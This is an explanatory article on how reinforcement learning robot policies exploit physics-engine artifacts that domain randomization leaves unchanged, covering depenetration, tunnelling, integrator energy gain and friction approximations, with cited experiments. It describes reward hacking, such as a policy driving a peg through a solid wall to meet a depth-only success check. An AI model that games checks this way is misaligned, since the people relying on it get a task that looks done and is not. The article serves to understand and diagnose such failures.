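# How reinforcement learning agents exploit simulator errors that domain randomization leaves in place

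## Simulators, domain randomization and shared artifacts

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. What the agent learns is a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training runs in episodes, each of them one attempt at the task. If an episode lasts $T$ steps and step $t$ brings reward $r_t$, the return of the episode is

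$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ the return is simply the total reward. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as high as possible.

Training on a physical robot is slow and somewhat dangerous. Early on, a policy acts more or less at random, which can damage the robot or whatever stands near it. Training also takes a very large number of attempts. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table, and each policy needed about 100 million samples. At 0.04 seconds or more per action, a physical robot would need over 46 days of uninterrupted motion to collect them. In simulation it took about eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor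 cores. Simulators that run on graphics processors have since become much faster. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a four-legged robot's walking policy now takes minutes to train.

A simulator's physics engine computes motion and contact. Common engines include MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet. The engine advances time in physics steps, usually of a few milliseconds each. In each step, it calculates the forces, finds which bodies touch, and uses a formula called the integrator to compute the next positions and velocities from the current ones. Because these calculations are approximate, two simulated bodies can overlap where real ones could not. This overlap is called interpenetration, and the engine's process of pushing the bodies apart again is called depenetration. Ordinary code outside the engine starts each episode, computes the reward and checks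 whether the robot has succeeded.

A policy's simulated return is the total reward it earns in the simulator, and its real return is the total reward it would earn in reality. The reality gap is the difference between its performance in the simulator and in reality, though usage varies. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this difference the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines a "sim-to-real gap" as the simulated score minus the real one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one phenomenon, but they are worth distinguishing because a policy can perform worse in reality without having exploited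 the simulator.

### Domain randomization

Developers could try to close the gap by building a better simulator, and they do, but no simulator is exact. Domain randomization accepts the inexactness and trains the policy in many versions of the simulator at once. Each version is an instance. The basic procedure goes like this:

1. Choose which parameters to vary, and a range or probability distribution for each.
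2. At the start of an episode, draw one value for every parameter. The draw defines an instance.
3. Run the episode with the current policy in that instance, and record the observations, actions and rewards.
4. After a batch of episodes, change the policy in the direction that raises its average return over the instances.
5. Repeat with fresh draws until the average stops improving.

Written as an objective, with $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network, $\xi$ for the list of drawn parameters and $J(\theta, \xi)$ for the expected return in the instance that $\xi$ defines, the procedure seeks

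$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ J(\theta, \xi) \right].$$

The policy has to do well on average over the distribution $p(\xi)$, so a trick that works only at one friction value earns little reward. Researchers hope that, for the policy, the real world will be like another sample from this distribution.

Most parameters stay constant within an episode but should change between episodes. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives one reason for keeping them constant, using a stack of cubes as an example. If the cubes changed size at every step while their positions stayed fixed, they would separate or overlap, and the stack would move for no physical reason. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) distinguishes domain randomization, which keeps drawing new values, from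 older robust control methods, which fixed a set of variants at the outset.

Domain randomization is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to work by Jakobi and others in 1995, who added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot. The puck experiment of 2017 is a good historical example of the modern form because it measured how much randomization helped. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters, and their best policy, a network with memory, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. A network without memory, trained in a single unvaried simulator, succeeded in none of ten. These two policies differ in both memory and randomization, but the same memoryless network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from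 the randomization, though the trial counts are small.

Some parameters mattered more than others. When the experimenters stopped varying the time between actions, the success rate on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. When they removed the simulated sensor noise instead, it fell to 25%. Fixing the masses of the arm's links reduced it only to 64%.

### What varies and what usually stays fixed

The list of varied quantities has not changed much since. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) names mass, inertia and centre of mass, friction and contact parameters, motor strength and delay, sensor errors, and outside disturbances. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a widely used training framework, adds gravity, as well as textures, materials and lighting for visual randomization. The ranges used for the object-handling humanoid in *Pro-HOI* (2026) and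 the kitchen robot in *SimVLA* (2026) are typical.

| Quantity | Example of the variation |
|---|---|
| Mass | Each link of the arm from 0.25 to 4 times its default (Peng and colleagues) |
| Friction | Static coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6 (*Pro-HOI*) |
| Controller gains | From 0.5 to 2 times the default (Peng and colleagues) |
| Delay | 0.04 seconds between actions, plus a random extra that averages 1 to 8 milliseconds (Peng and colleagues) |
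| Sensor noise | Random error of 5% of each reading's usual spread (Peng and colleagues) |
| Pushes | Disturbances of up to 0.5 metres per second in each horizontal direction (*Pro-HOI*) |
| Scene | 5 kitchen types, 50 tables, 31 chairs, 21 cabinet materials (*SimVLA*) |

Nearly all the randomized parameters describe the robot, the objects or the sensors, and very few describe the physics engine. Every instance usually has the same contact solver (the routine that resolves contacts), the same integrator, the same simplified shapes used to detect collisions between objects, and the same check for whether an episode succeeded.

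The puck experiment shows how easy this is to overlook. It randomized the "timestep between actions", which varies the control delay but can sound like a change to the integrator. MuJoCo's physics step stayed at 0.002 seconds throughout.

Muratore and colleagues count the geometry of bodies and the parameters of the contact model among the quantities that developers typically vary. *Physical AI* lists the time step and the solver's tolerance among a simulator's parameters, next to mass and friction, so developers could in principle randomize those too. But the same solver still computes the contacts when randomization makes them stiffer or softer.

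According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, domain randomization can help when the real system lies within or near the variations represented in training, but it gives no guarantee for arbitrary conditions. Widening the ranges does not solve this problem, because a policy that must cope with very different instances tends to become cautious and imprecise in all of them.

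### A wrong value, a missing effect, a shared artifact

Whether reality lies near the training instances depends on what is wrong with the simulator. *Physical AI* tells users of a physics engine to check for "parameter values, missing mechanisms, solver artifacts", which are three distinct faults. They could all occur in a hypothetical task where a robot arm must push a peg into a tight hole in a metal block. The reward grows with the depth of the peg's tip below the block's surface, and the success check depends only on that depth.

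Suppose first that the simulator has a wrong parameter value, such as friction that is too low. The policy learns a gentle push, and on the real block the peg stops halfway. Muratore and colleagues write that simulators often underestimate friction, and that the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get the robot moving at all. Domain randomization works well for this kind of error because training over a range of friction values that includes the true one exposes the policy to cases where the gentle push fails.

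A simulator may model friction correctly but leave out another physical effect, such as the bending of a real gripper's rubber pads. If the simulated gripper is rigid, no randomized value of mass or friction will make its pads bend. *Physical AI* makes this point about rubber pads and about cables that twist. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery whose voltage sags under load, so that a real motor delivers less torque than the simulated one.

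Randomization sometimes helps here anyway, because a policy that can correct itself under many conditions may also correct for one it was not trained on. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of chips under the real puck, and the policy still succeeded 91% of the time, although no simulator instance had contained anything like it.

A real peg held slightly crooked jams against the side of the hole. In the simulator, a hard enough shove drives the crooked peg into the wall, the engine's depenetration pushes it onward instead of back, and it passes through solid metal until its tip reaches the required depth. The policy then receives the full return. Behaviour like this, which comes from the simulator's approximations or bugs and has no physical counterpart, is a simulator artifact. An artifact present in every instance, or nearly every one, is a shared artifact. A heavier peg or a rougher block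 still passes through or gives way, because randomization leaves the solver and the collision shapes unchanged. The shove therefore raises the average return over instances instead of lowering it. The example is invented but plausible. *IndustReal* (2023), on robotic assembly, measured how deeply simulated plugs and sockets overlapped during training. *Physical AI* lists false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide, as other things a policy can learn to use.

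Whether an inaccuracy is an artifact or an acceptable approximation depends on the task. MuJoCo deliberately lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart softly. According to *Physical AI*, this soft contact, once calibrated, can model a rubber fingertip more accurately than perfectly rigid contact. In a tight insertion, however, it can let a part slide into place where the real part would bind.

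### Exploits and poor transfer

An exploit is learned behaviour whose simulated return depends on a simulator artifact. The shove through the wall is an example. It also fits the usual description of specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means satisfying the stated objective without achieving the intended result, though it is debated whether every exploit does.

The gentle push is hard to classify because, like the shove, it earns its simulated return thanks to an error and would lose that return if someone corrected the error. But the gentle push would work on some real block, such as a well-oiled one, so the policy has solved the task under the wrong conditions and transfers badly. The shove would not work on any real block, because its return comes from an event that cannot happen.

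A drop between simulated and real performance does not show whether a policy exploited a simulator error or just specialized in the conditions it trained on. In the puck experiment, the memoryless policy trained without randomization succeeded in 51% of simulated episodes and in none of the real trials. It may have depended on an error in MuJoCo, or it may have specialized in one set of masses and delays. Some drop is normal even without a simulator artifact. Muratore and colleagues describe a bias that makes a policy look better in the simulator instances it trained on than it will in new ones from the same distribution. This bias is always optimistic, but on average it shrinks as the number of training instances grows. Developers can also run a sim-to-sim test, in which they try the policy in a different physics engine without retraining it. A drop there can suggest that the policy depended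 on the first engine, but it does not show whether the policy exploited that engine's errors or only adapted to its usual behavior.

Direct evidence of exploitation comes from checking where a policy's return arises. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) did this for simulators that were neural networks trained on recordings of a walking robot. The recordings contained no falls. In the single-network simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 episodes under ordinary simulated physics. The paper's conclusion is that reinforcement learning had led the policies to the region where the simulator was wrong in their favour. Errors in a learned simulator have different causes from those in a physics engine, but in both, an exploit requires an error that favours the policy.

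Artifacts can also work against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined simulated tests in which a robot puts an object down correctly but the simulator then flings it away, so the episode counts as a failure. The cause was a false contact, which the paper traced to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. The policies gained nothing from this artifact, so they were not exploiting it.

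## How physics engines produce motion without a physical cause

The shove that drives a crooked peg through solid metal works because of calculations that cover a few milliseconds of simulated time. A physics engine builds every motion, plausible or absurd, by repeating one short routine, the physics step, hundreds of times per simulated second. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe its stages. For a cube resting on a floor, with a physics step of 2 milliseconds, they go roughly like this:

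1. Detect collisions. The engine finds the bodies that touch or overlap. For each pair it computes the shortest displacement that would separate them, which gives the depth of the overlap and the direction in which the contact should push.
2. Compute contact forces. Gravity alone would give the cube a downward speed of about 0.02 metres per second by the end of the step. The contact solver looks for a force from the floor that cancels it.
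3. Integrate. The integrator uses the forces to update the cube's velocity, and the velocity to update its position.
4. Correct overlaps. If the cube has sunk into the floor, the engine pushes it out, in this step or over the next few. Many engines do this inside stage 2, by having the solver aim for a small outward speed instead of zero.

Computing the contact forces is the hardest part. A contact can push but not pull, and only while the bodies touch. Friction can be at most the friction coefficient times the pressing force, and it must oppose any sliding. These conditions are hard to satisfy all at once for a robot with many contacts, so engines relax one or another of them. Le Lidec and colleagues conclude that every existing method compromises on accuracy, robustness or speed.

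### Energy from the integrator

The integrator can go wrong without any contact at all. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, with no friction. It oscillates with angular frequency $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$, and if $x$ is its position and $v$ its velocity, its energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m \left( v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 \right).$$

In reality this energy is constant. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, computes both new values from the old ones, with $h$ for the length of the physics step:

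$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h \omega^2 x_n.$$

Putting the new values into the energy formula gives two cross terms, $+2h\omega^2 x_n v_n$ and $-2h\omega^2 x_n v_n$, which cancel. What remains is

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\, E_n.$$

In a plot of $\omega x$ against $v$, the true motion follows a circle whose squared radius is proportional to the energy. Each explicit Euler step moves along the tangent, so it always lands slightly outside the circle it started on.

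With $\omega = 10$ radians per second and $h = 0.01$ seconds, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After 100 steps, or one second, the spring has about 2.7 times its initial energy. If a developer randomizes the mass by 20% either way, the heaviest version ends the second with 2.3 times its initial energy and the lightest with 3.5 times. The energy grows for any mass because $1 + \omega^2 h^2$ is always greater than 1. A shorter step only slows the growth, and with $h = 0.005$ seconds the energy still grows by 65% in a second.

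Damping can stop this growth. With a damping ratio $\zeta$ (the damping as a fraction of the minimum that prevents oscillation), the growth factor becomes $1 - 2\zeta\omega h + \omega^2 h^2$, which falls below 1 once $\zeta$ exceeds $\omega h / 2$. In this example 5% damping is enough. Randomizing damping up to 10%, for example, would remove the free energy from about half the instances.

Semi-implicit Euler changes one thing. It updates the velocity first, and then moves the mass with the new velocity instead of the old one:

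$$v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_{n+1}.$$

This scheme exactly conserves the quantity $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$. The last term's magnitude is at most $\omega h/2$ times the sum of the other two, so the energy in the example oscillates within about 5% of a fixed value. This limit holds only while $\omega h$ is below 2, so if the spring is too stiff for the time step, the energy still grows without bound.

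Most robotics engines use semi-implicit Euler or a more complex integrator. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX, and reported that all five relied on Euler integration for contact. MuJoCo also offered a Runge-Kutta integrator, which evaluates the forces several times within a step. Le Lidec and colleagues use semi-implicit Euler for their tests and mention more advanced implicit integrators in MuJoCo and the robotics engine Drake. Implicit integrators calculate forces from the state at the end of the step, which keeps them stable under stiff forces.

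So the growing spring is a textbook fault, and a developer is unlikely to meet it in exactly this form. It can come back through forces that the developer's own code adds from outside. Suppose a joint controller applies a damping force $-cv$ based on the velocity at the start of the step. The new velocity is then

$$v_{n+1} = \left(1 - \frac{hc}{m}\right) v_n,$$

and if $hc/m$ is greater than 2, the damper reverses the motion and makes it faster at every step. Light parts reach this limit first. Erez and colleagues simulated a robot hand with joint damping of 0.005 newton-metre-seconds per radian. A finger segment of 10 grams and 2 centimetres, taken by itself, would become unstable at that damping with steps of more than about half a millisecond.

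A better integrator helps mainly when objects are not in contact. In tests by Erez and colleagues, Runge-Kutta conserved energy orders of magnitude better than semi-implicit Euler without contact, but it lost this advantage as soon as there was contact. The accuracy of higher-order integrators depends on smooth motion, and an impact changes velocity almost instantly.

### How fast an overlap turns into speed

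Some overlap between objects is unavoidable in an engine that advances in steps. A falling cube is above the floor at one step and partly inside it at the next. A strong motor can also press a part into its neighbour, and a task can start with two objects already overlapping. One version of PhysX sometimes computed a deep overlap between objects that were not touching.

To remove an overlap, an engine usually gives the body a velocity. If the overlap has depth $d$ and the engine removes it in time $t$, the body leaves at roughly

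$$v_{\text{exit}} \approx \frac{d}{t}.$$

If the engine removes a 20-millimetre overlap in one 4-millisecond step, it pushes the body out at 5 metres per second. The body keeps that speed after the overlap has gone and could rise more than a metre. If the engine spreads the same correction over ten steps, the body leaves at 0.5 metres per second and rises about a centimetre.

MuJoCo and PhysX separate overlapping bodies differently. MuJoCo uses soft contact, which acts like a damped spring and pulls the overlap towards zero with a default time constant of 20 milliseconds. PhysX uses hard contact, which pushes the bodies apart within the time step, up to a maximum depenetration speed that the developer can set.

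*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* compares how the physics engines PhysX and MuJoCo remove overlap between objects. Each simulation began with a 10-gram can at rest in a basket, with no robot present, and ran for half a second in 4-millisecond steps. The can overlapped the basket by at least 5 millimetres in nearly all of the 300 starting poses. It counted as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres. PhysX, with the settings of the RoboTwin benchmark, removed the overlap in about 2.6 milliseconds and threw the can in 91% of poses, with a median landing distance of a metre and a half. MuJoCo took 38.6 milliseconds and threw the can in 5% of poses.

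Making the can ten times heavier hardly changed the PhysX result, and the can flew out in 90% of poses. This makes sense if the solver targets a velocity, because it then applies whatever force that velocity requires. The heavier can left at 6.86 metres per second instead of 8.77, but with about six times the kinetic energy. Increasing the number of solver iterations left the share of throws at 90% and roughly doubled the exit speed. Setting the maximum depenetration speed to 1 metre per second reduced the share to 65%, and setting it to 0.1 reduced the share to zero.

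The contrast is as much between settings as between engines. When the experimenters shortened MuJoCo's time constant to 8 milliseconds, it threw the can in 42% of poses. Bullet behaved like MuJoCo at its default setting and worse than PhysX after they raised its error correction, as a simpler test shows, in which they pushed the can straight down into the basket's floor:

| Engine and setting | Exit speed from 10 mm deep | Exit speed from 20 mm deep |
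|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, error correction raised to 0.8 | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

Dividing overlap depth by time predicts an object's speed only roughly. The prediction fits PhysX fairly well at 20 millimetres, but at 10 millimetres it would be 2.5 metres per second, and the can hardly moved. An engine can therefore seem to handle every ordinary contact correctly and still throw objects when they overlap deeply enough.

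Slow correction also causes problems, because the objects occupy the same space until they separate. With the limit of 0.1 metres per second, PhysX took 169 milliseconds to separate the can from the basket. A soft or slow contact can stay overlapped for as long as a robot keeps pressing. In an assembly task, this may be worse than a throw, since the part seems to have gone in. A developer cannot make MuJoCo's contact arbitrarily quick either, because the engine does not accept a time constant shorter than two physics steps. When the experimenters switched that check off, the simulation diverged.

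### Contacts in the wrong place, or none at all

Most engines look for overlaps only at the end of each step, so a fast body can be in front of a wall at one check and behind it at the next. This is tunnelling. A ball of diameter $D$ touches a wall of thickness $w$ along a path of length $D + w$, and in one step it travels $vh$. If

$$vh > D + w,$$

it can cross without the engine ever detecting a contact. For a 10-millimetre ball, a 5-millimetre wall and a 4-millisecond step, the limit is 3.75 metres per second. The exit speeds in the stress test were often higher than that, so depenetration from one wall could send an object straight through the next.

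A ball moving at half that speed, about 1.9 metres per second, can also get through, because it can go from touching the wall to being more than halfway through it in a single step. The engine detects the overlap, but it separates bodies along the shortest displacement, which now leads to the far side, so depenetration pushes the ball the rest of the way through. The crooked peg passes through its block in the same way, but with a steady push instead of high speed. The inequality doesn't include the ball's mass or friction, so randomizing them doesn't affect whether the ball gets through unless it also changes the ball's speed.

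An engine could avoid tunnelling by calculating the exact moment of each collision. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that most robotics simulators don't do this because predicting every collision in a complex scene is intractable. Some engines can sweep a fast body along its path to find the first collision, but this takes extra computation. Some research methods guarantee that no step ends with two bodies intersecting, but according to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, neither PhysX nor MuJoCo guarantees this.

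Contacts can also be in the wrong place because the engine computes them from a different shape than the one shown on screen. The standard algorithm for finding the distance between two bodies works only on convex shapes, which have no hollows or holes, so developers cut hollow objects into convex pieces. In RoboTwin, the can has 22 pieces and the basket has 54. If the pieces are too coarse, a mug's handle may have no opening, or a smooth rim may have a small ledge where two pieces meet. A gripper could then lift the simulated object by a ledge that the real one lacks, and could do so in every instance.

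Bullet adds a further inaccuracy by surrounding shapes with a thin margin. In the stress test each margin was 1 millimetre, so every overlap was 2 millimetres deeper than the overlap between the drawn shapes. This error is negligible for a walking robot, but it may be larger than the difference in width between a tight peg and its hole.

### Approximate friction and unfinished solutions

In Coulomb's law of friction, the sideways force $\lambda_T$ at a contact can point in any direction, as long as its size is at most $\mu \lambda_N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $\lambda_N$ the pressing force. The allowed forces form a circular cone. Some solvers replace the cone with a four-sided pyramid, because flat sides make the equations linear. Each of the two sideways components then has its own limit:

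$$|\lambda_x| \le \mu \lambda_N, \qquad |\lambda_y| \le \mu \lambda_N.$$

A four-sided friction pyramid gives the correct maximum friction force along each axis, but along a diagonal both components can reach their limits together, making the total $\sqrt{2}\,\mu\lambda_N$, or 41% too high. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube sliding across a plane with this approximation, the cube veered sideways instead of going straight. A pyramid with more sides reduces the error but takes longer to compute. Randomizing $\mu$ changes the pyramid's width but not the directions of its corners.

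MuJoCo and Drake keep the round friction cone but relax a different law. They let a contact push on a body that is already moving away, if the body is also sliding. A sliding body therefore interacts with a surface across a small gap of $h \mu v$, where $h$ is the time step, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $v$ is the sliding speed. At 1 metre per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 2-millisecond step, the gap is 1 millimetre. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a cube under this model, it began to bounce because the floor did work on it that a real floor cannot do. They note that researchers still disagree about whether the gap matters for robotics.

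The RaiSim simulator corrects the bouncing, but friction then no longer points exactly against the motion. In the same experiments, the cube it simulated lost too little energy and slid too fast.

MuJoCo softens contacts sideways as well as vertically, so friction behaves somewhat like viscous drag, and a contact that should hold still can slip. Le Lidec and colleagues call the added softness a numerical trick without physical justification, because MuJoCo sets it from the equations it has to solve rather than from the material.

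Even a good contact model gives wrong forces if the solver stops too soon. A common method, projected Gauss-Seidel, adjusts the force at one contact at a time and cycles through the contacts until the forces stop changing or it reaches an iteration limit. Bullet, PhysX and ODE have all used it as a default. It converges poorly when contacts depend strongly on each other. When Le Lidec and colleagues put a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube, the contact-by-contact methods failed to converge within 10,000 iterations, while methods that treat all the contacts together succeeded.

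A heavy robot arm that grips a light object through several fingers is a milder case of the same problem as that stack. RoboTwin's PhysX settings allow the solver 10 iterations for positions and 1 for velocities. Any error that remains can make objects overlap, and the engine then has to push them apart.

Unfinished or ambiguous solutions can also affect what a policy observes. When a cube rests on four corners, many combinations of forces keep it still. Contact-by-contact solvers sometimes produce one in which the corners pull against each other and stretch the cube. The cube's motion is correct, but a simulated force sensor would return values that no real sensor would.

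### How much the engines disagree

Erez and colleagues wanted to measure numerical error for any robot, including those whose motion has no exact solution to compare against. They ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond and used the result as that engine's reference. Then they doubled the step repeatedly, up to 32 milliseconds, and measured how far short pieces of the motion departed from the reference. MuJoCo was the most consistent, by orders of magnitude on most systems, and PhysX and Havok were the least. All three researchers disclosed that they were developers of MuJoCo.

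The most telling test in "Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics" used a simulated robot hand that holds a capsule while the arm swings. The longest time step at which the hand kept hold of the capsule was 1/32 of a millisecond in Bullet, 1/4 in ODE, 2 in PhysX and 16 in MuJoCo. Every engine held the capsule if the step was short enough, so the capsule fell because of the step length and not because of the physics each engine was modeling.

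The joint controllers may explain part of the difference. MuJoCo's built-in controller used implicit damping, whereas the experimenters wrote explicit damping, which can speed up a light finger, for Bullet. The test also left out boxes and detailed meshes because collision detection for those was a large topic in itself. An engine whose results match those from a short time step can still model the world inaccurately, because the measure excludes errors in the contact model.

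In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared physics engines with recordings of 550 real tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They searched for the friction, stiffness and damping with which each engine best reproduced the tosses. The average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width for Drake, 14.9% for Bullet and 25.1% for MuJoCo, whose impacts were softer and lasted longer. These are best-case figures because the parameters were fitted to the same kind of toss. The time step was under a millisecond, and shortening it did not improve the predictions, so a coarse step does not explain the errors.

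A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the best fitted value was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. The fitted coefficient seems to be compensating for other errors in each contact model. Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, fitted six contact models to measured impacts and also found the resulting parameters hard to interpret physically. A domain randomization range around the measured value may therefore be the wrong one. For example, varying friction by 50% either side of 0.18 would miss Bullet's best value.

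Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. Both engines reproduced the vertical motion well during the 50 milliseconds around impact. The largest errors came when the robot landed on its heels, and the simulated robot twisted more than the real one. This is probably because both engines represented contact as separate points, and a point cannot resist twisting the way a patch of rubber can.

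Acosta and colleagues were fairly positive overall. The engines captured most of the motion across a wide range of contact parameters, which is a fair argument against dismissing simulated impacts as fiction. But the recordings came from tossed cubes and a hand-designed jumping controller. Neither involved a search for states in which the engine's errors would benefit an agent, so an engine could reproduce all the recordings well and still contain many exploitable errors.

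Contact models differ more in their effects on harder terrain. Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt several of them in one program, so that only the contact calculation varied, and used each to simulate Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. Its controller continually replanned the motion to keep a target speed. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of model made little difference because the feet mostly stuck. On ground with bumps of about 10 centimetres and a coefficient of 0.3, the feet slid and the robot's speed clearly depended on the model. The contact-by-contact solver also sometimes reached its iteration limit. Developers often add slippery, uneven ground to simulations on purpose to make policies more robust.

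Randomization seldom covers these differences, since developers rarely vary any contact parameter except friction, as Acosta and colleagues observe.

Physics engines' faults change from one release to the next. In 2015, PhysX and Havok ignored Coriolis forces, which affect rotating bodies, and Erez and colleagues considered this enough to make both unsuitable for accurate robotics. Much robot training now relies on PhysX, which had reached at least version 5.9.0 by October 2026. MuJoCo has become free and open source, so users can inspect and change its solver.

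However, the engine in use is often older than the newest release. RoboTwin 2.0 runs on PhysX 5.3.1, which is bundled with the SAPIEN simulator and is still the version in SAPIEN 3.0.3. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* audited the LIBERO benchmark on MuJoCo 3.2.3, RoboCasa on MuJoCo 3.3.1, and RoboDojo on PhysX through Isaac Sim 5.1.0. To know which errors a policy has trained with, a developer therefore needs the bundled engine's version number as well as its name.

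## How training finds an artifact and learns to use it

A physics engine's errors affect a policy only if training encounters them. Reinforcement learning tries a very large number of actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. This process finds errors fairly well, even though it doesn't inspect the engine's code or look for them.

### From a first accident to a learned behaviour

In the peg task, a policy could learn to shove the crooked peg through solid metal like this:

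1. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and training draws actions at random from these probabilities. Early on, the draws are close to noise. In one episode the arm happens to press hard while the peg is crooked, and the engine pushes the peg through the wall.
2. The reward code measures the depth of the tip and gives the episode the full return, which is far more than a typical episode earns at this stage.
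3. The training algorithm compares this return with the recent average and makes every action in the episode slightly more likely. It cannot tell which of them mattered.
4. The next batch of episodes contains a few more hard, crooked shoves, and some of these go through too. Irrelevant movements turn up equally often in good and bad episodes, so their changes cancel out over many batches. The shove's probability keeps rising.
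5. As the average return rises, an ordinary push that leaves the peg halfway in falls below it, and the algorithm makes that push less likely.

In its simplest form, the update after one episode is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, $b$ is the average return and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The gradient points in the direction that makes the actions more likely, and $R - b$ determines how far the weights move and whether they move forwards or backwards. A return that comes from a depenetration error has exactly the same effect as one from a clean insertion.

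A policy doesn't need to observe a simulator error to learn which actions tend to come before it. In the benchmark episodes that *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* examined, the engine could launch an object within a single physics step, between two camera frames.

A small model gives an idea of the pace. Suppose the policy shoves in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and a shove brings $G$ more return than anything else it does. If $p$ depends on one adjustable weight $z$ through the standard formula $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, an average update changes it by about

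$$\Delta p \approx \alpha G\, p^2 (1 - p)^2.$$

For a rare action, $p^2$ is tiny. One factor of $p$ is there because the action seldom appears in the data, and the other because its probability barely changes when $z$ does. If $\alpha G = 1$ and the policy starts out shoving in 1 episode in 1,000, it needs about 1,000 updates to reach 1 in 2. Roughly the first 900 raise the rate to 1 in 100, while going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 takes about 13. Practical algorithms rescale their updates, so these numbers don't predict how long real training would take. But a developer who watches the average return could see nothing unusual for most of the training and then a sudden jump.

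### What makes discovery likely

The most obvious reason training finds an artifact is the number of attempts it makes. If each attempt has probability $p$ of triggering the artifact by accident, the chance of triggering it at least once in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^N$. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, Pham (2026) trained each policy in 4,096 copies of the simulator at once, for 3,000 rounds of updates. That makes over 12 million short stretches of experience, so an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per stretch would happen about 12 times on average.

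An artifact that requires several unlikely actions in a row is much harder to find. If each action has a 1 in 10 chance, a sequence of six has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The artifact is easier to find if the policy has already learned part of the sequence for another reason.

Fast, forceful actions help an agent find artifacts because tunnelling, deep overlaps and many other engine errors require speed or force. A policy with weak simulated motors may never trigger them. According to *Physical AI*, the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and softness of the constraints determine which artifacts the optimizer can find.

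The reward for a failed attempt also matters. Suppose a successful shove gets a reward of 10, a failed one gets 1, and the best ordinary push so far gets 4. The shove is then worth more on average if it works over a third of the time. A penalty for pressing hard would raise that threshold, but the peg task has none.

An artifact that the policy can trigger reliably is therefore more useful to it than one that appears at random. Simulators mostly give the same result for the same state and action, so a policy that learns to repeat the approach can make the shove work more often. The policy can't learn to exploit an error that comes from numerical noise it can't influence.

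Training does not always have to find an artifact by chance. When contact is soft, pressing harder makes the peg sink slightly further into the wall. The reward therefore rises a little with force from the first episodes, so the policy can move towards the artifact in small steps.

The learned simulators in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* may have had a slope of this kind. Even when the experimenters supplied the true history, the single-network simulators, which had no falls to learn from, predicted a real fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. Unstable walking therefore carried almost no penalty. The failed policies' simulated states and commands ended up 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original authors' policy.

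### Evolved creatures that moved for free

Researchers ran into this problem long before deep reinforcement learning, in experiments with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. They don't need a gradient, but they too select only on the score.

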